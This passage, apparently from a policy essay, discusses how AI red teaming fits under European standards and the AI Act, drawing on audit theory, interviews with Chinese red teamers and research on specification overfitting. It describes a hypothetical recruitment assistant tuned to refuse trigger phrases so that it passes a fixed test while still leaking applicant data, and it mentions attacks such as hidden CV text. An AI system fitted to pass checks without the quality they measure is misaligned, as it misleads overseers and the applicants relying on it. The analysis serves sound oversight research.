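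In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated these structures, such as a grievance procedure or a written policy, as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Over decades, the employers' idea of compliance had gradually become part of the law. The process could be quicker in AI because, under the European presumption, authorities must give weight to a quality system from the start.

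Michael Power, an accounting scholar, reached a related conclusion in *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and elsewhere. Auditors can seldom inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it, and the organisation learns to produce records that satisfy them. Power saw two ways this could go wrong. Staff may keep records for the auditor and carry on working as before, which he called decoupling, or the need to produce records may come to determine how they work, which he called colonisation.

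Either could happen to red teaming. Under decoupling, a team might attack a chatbot however it liked and write the plan afterwards. Under colonisation, a tester might drop a strange but promising idea because pursuing it would mean filling in a form. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit matches Power's description closely, since it checks a system of control. But his book argues from examples and doesn't measure how often audits fail, so it is more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting the results.

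### What red teamers in China described

Direct evidence about AI red teaming inside companies is limited. For *Organization Matters*, three researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who red teamed generative AI or worked closely with the task. Ten worked for technology companies, some of which tested other firms' products, and five were university researchers. Two were women, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. The researchers recruited through social networks and then through the first participants' contacts, so the group may not be typical even of Chinese red teamers.

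Several accounts resemble what Power described. One participant worked at a large social media platform in a team of four. Each member monitored a fixed set of keywords, and the team discussed those keywords without any broader goal. Red teaming often came just before release, too late to affect the design. Participants gave vague answers when asked whom the work was meant to protect, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers" of one company's shopping platform.

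A tester at an outsourcing firm described getting a system to invent weather disasters. The leadership first thought the results might make good publicity, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. He told the interviewers, "They want the blue team to win," meaning the defenders. Other workplaces had no separate blue team, because the same people attacked the system and suggested repairs.

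The researchers attribute such problems to resistance, inertia and "mediocracy" within organisations. They also borrow a distinction from organisational theory, between adopting a policy that nobody practises and practising something that doesn't achieve its purpose. An auditor can catch the first by asking for records, but the second is much harder to catch. The keyword team, for example, could have shown the auditor full records of work that may have missed most of what mattered.

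The interviews are evidence that managers and routines shape what red teams look for, but the study didn't compare companies that follow a standard with companies that don't, so it can't show that standards make this worse. A written rule about who may stop a test could have helped the tester with the weather disasters. Under the draft of EN 18286, a provider "can" set up a channel for staff to raise concerns anonymously, with protection from reprisals, but doesn't have to.

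### Fitting the product to the test

A company can also comply by changing its product to fit the test. Suppose the recruitment assistant had failed on a few prompts, and the developer had trained it to refuse any question containing the words "other applicants". The assistant would then pass the same 200 prompts. It would also refuse to say how many other applicants there were, and it might still leak details if asked about "the previous candidate".

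*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem its name. A system overfits to a specification when it improves on a chosen measure, such as a robustness score, at the expense of its main task or of the broader quality the measure stands for. The paper surveys 74 highly cited papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured a property such as robustness in addition to performance on the main task.

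In 62 of the papers, researchers also tried to improve the measure, and in 48 they checked how the attempt affected other measures, so at least 14 of the 62 did not include this check. Fifty-nine papers gave no advice on how developers should use the extra measure, and Roth and colleagues found only one with a concrete recommendation for getting a better system overall. These counts cover what researchers discussed and don't show how often overfitting happens in products. The survey also ended before any company could have tuned a system to a European AI standard.

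Roth and colleagues think the AI Act assumes, without saying so, that every requirement has a matching measure and that changing a system to pass one measure won't harm it overall. The second criticism is a little strong, because Article 15 requires accuracy as well as robustness, so a provider that ruined its system's accuracy to pass a robustness test would have a problem under the same article. The first is harder to answer, given how much trouble SC 42 has had with robustness alone. Roth and colleagues also expect that people harmed by a system will find it much harder, perhaps impossible, to win compensation if the system met a harmonised standard. "Impossible" seems too pessimistic, because an authority or a claimant can still argue that the standard did not cover the fault.

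There is good evidence from AI that a model can be fitted to a test without gaining the quality the test is meant to measure. For example, some networks withstood the Fast Gradient Sign Method but not stronger attacks. It is still uncertain whether companies will deliberately fit models to tests in this way to satisfy a standard.

### The case for a duty that someone can check

Defenders of standards can reply that a modest duty is better than an ambitious one if only the modest duty can be checked. An authority would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "test thoroughly", but it could prove that the company had no test plan, or that it had released a product after the product missed the company's own limit. The consumer organisation ANEC has welcomed EN 18286 on similar grounds. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the standard as turning legal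 requirements into "practical processes which can be verified".

Edelman's findings lend this reply some support. American employers could invent their own signs of compliance because the law was vague, and a standard that fixes its terms leaves providers less room to do the same. There is also evidence that some formal structures work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management, but making particular people responsible for the goal was more effective. EN 18286 also requires providers to assign responsibilities. This gives some reason for hope, but diversifying management is too different from red teaming chatbots for the study to predict how well the standard will work.

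The reply works best where the ideal is still required alongside the checkable duty. Under the AI Act, a provider with a perfect quality system must still make its product "as resilient as possible". The reply works less well for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when no law sets requirements for the product itself. It is weakest when the checkable part is also the easy part, as it was for the developer of the recruitment assistant, which set its own limit, chose its own prompts and passed.

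A committee could ask for more without agreeing on a pass mark. Feffer and colleagues wanted every red-teaming report to disclose what it leaves out. A standard could therefore require testers to list the kinds of attack they considered but didn't try. The list would at least include the hidden text in the CV, and an auditor could check for it as easily as for a signature.
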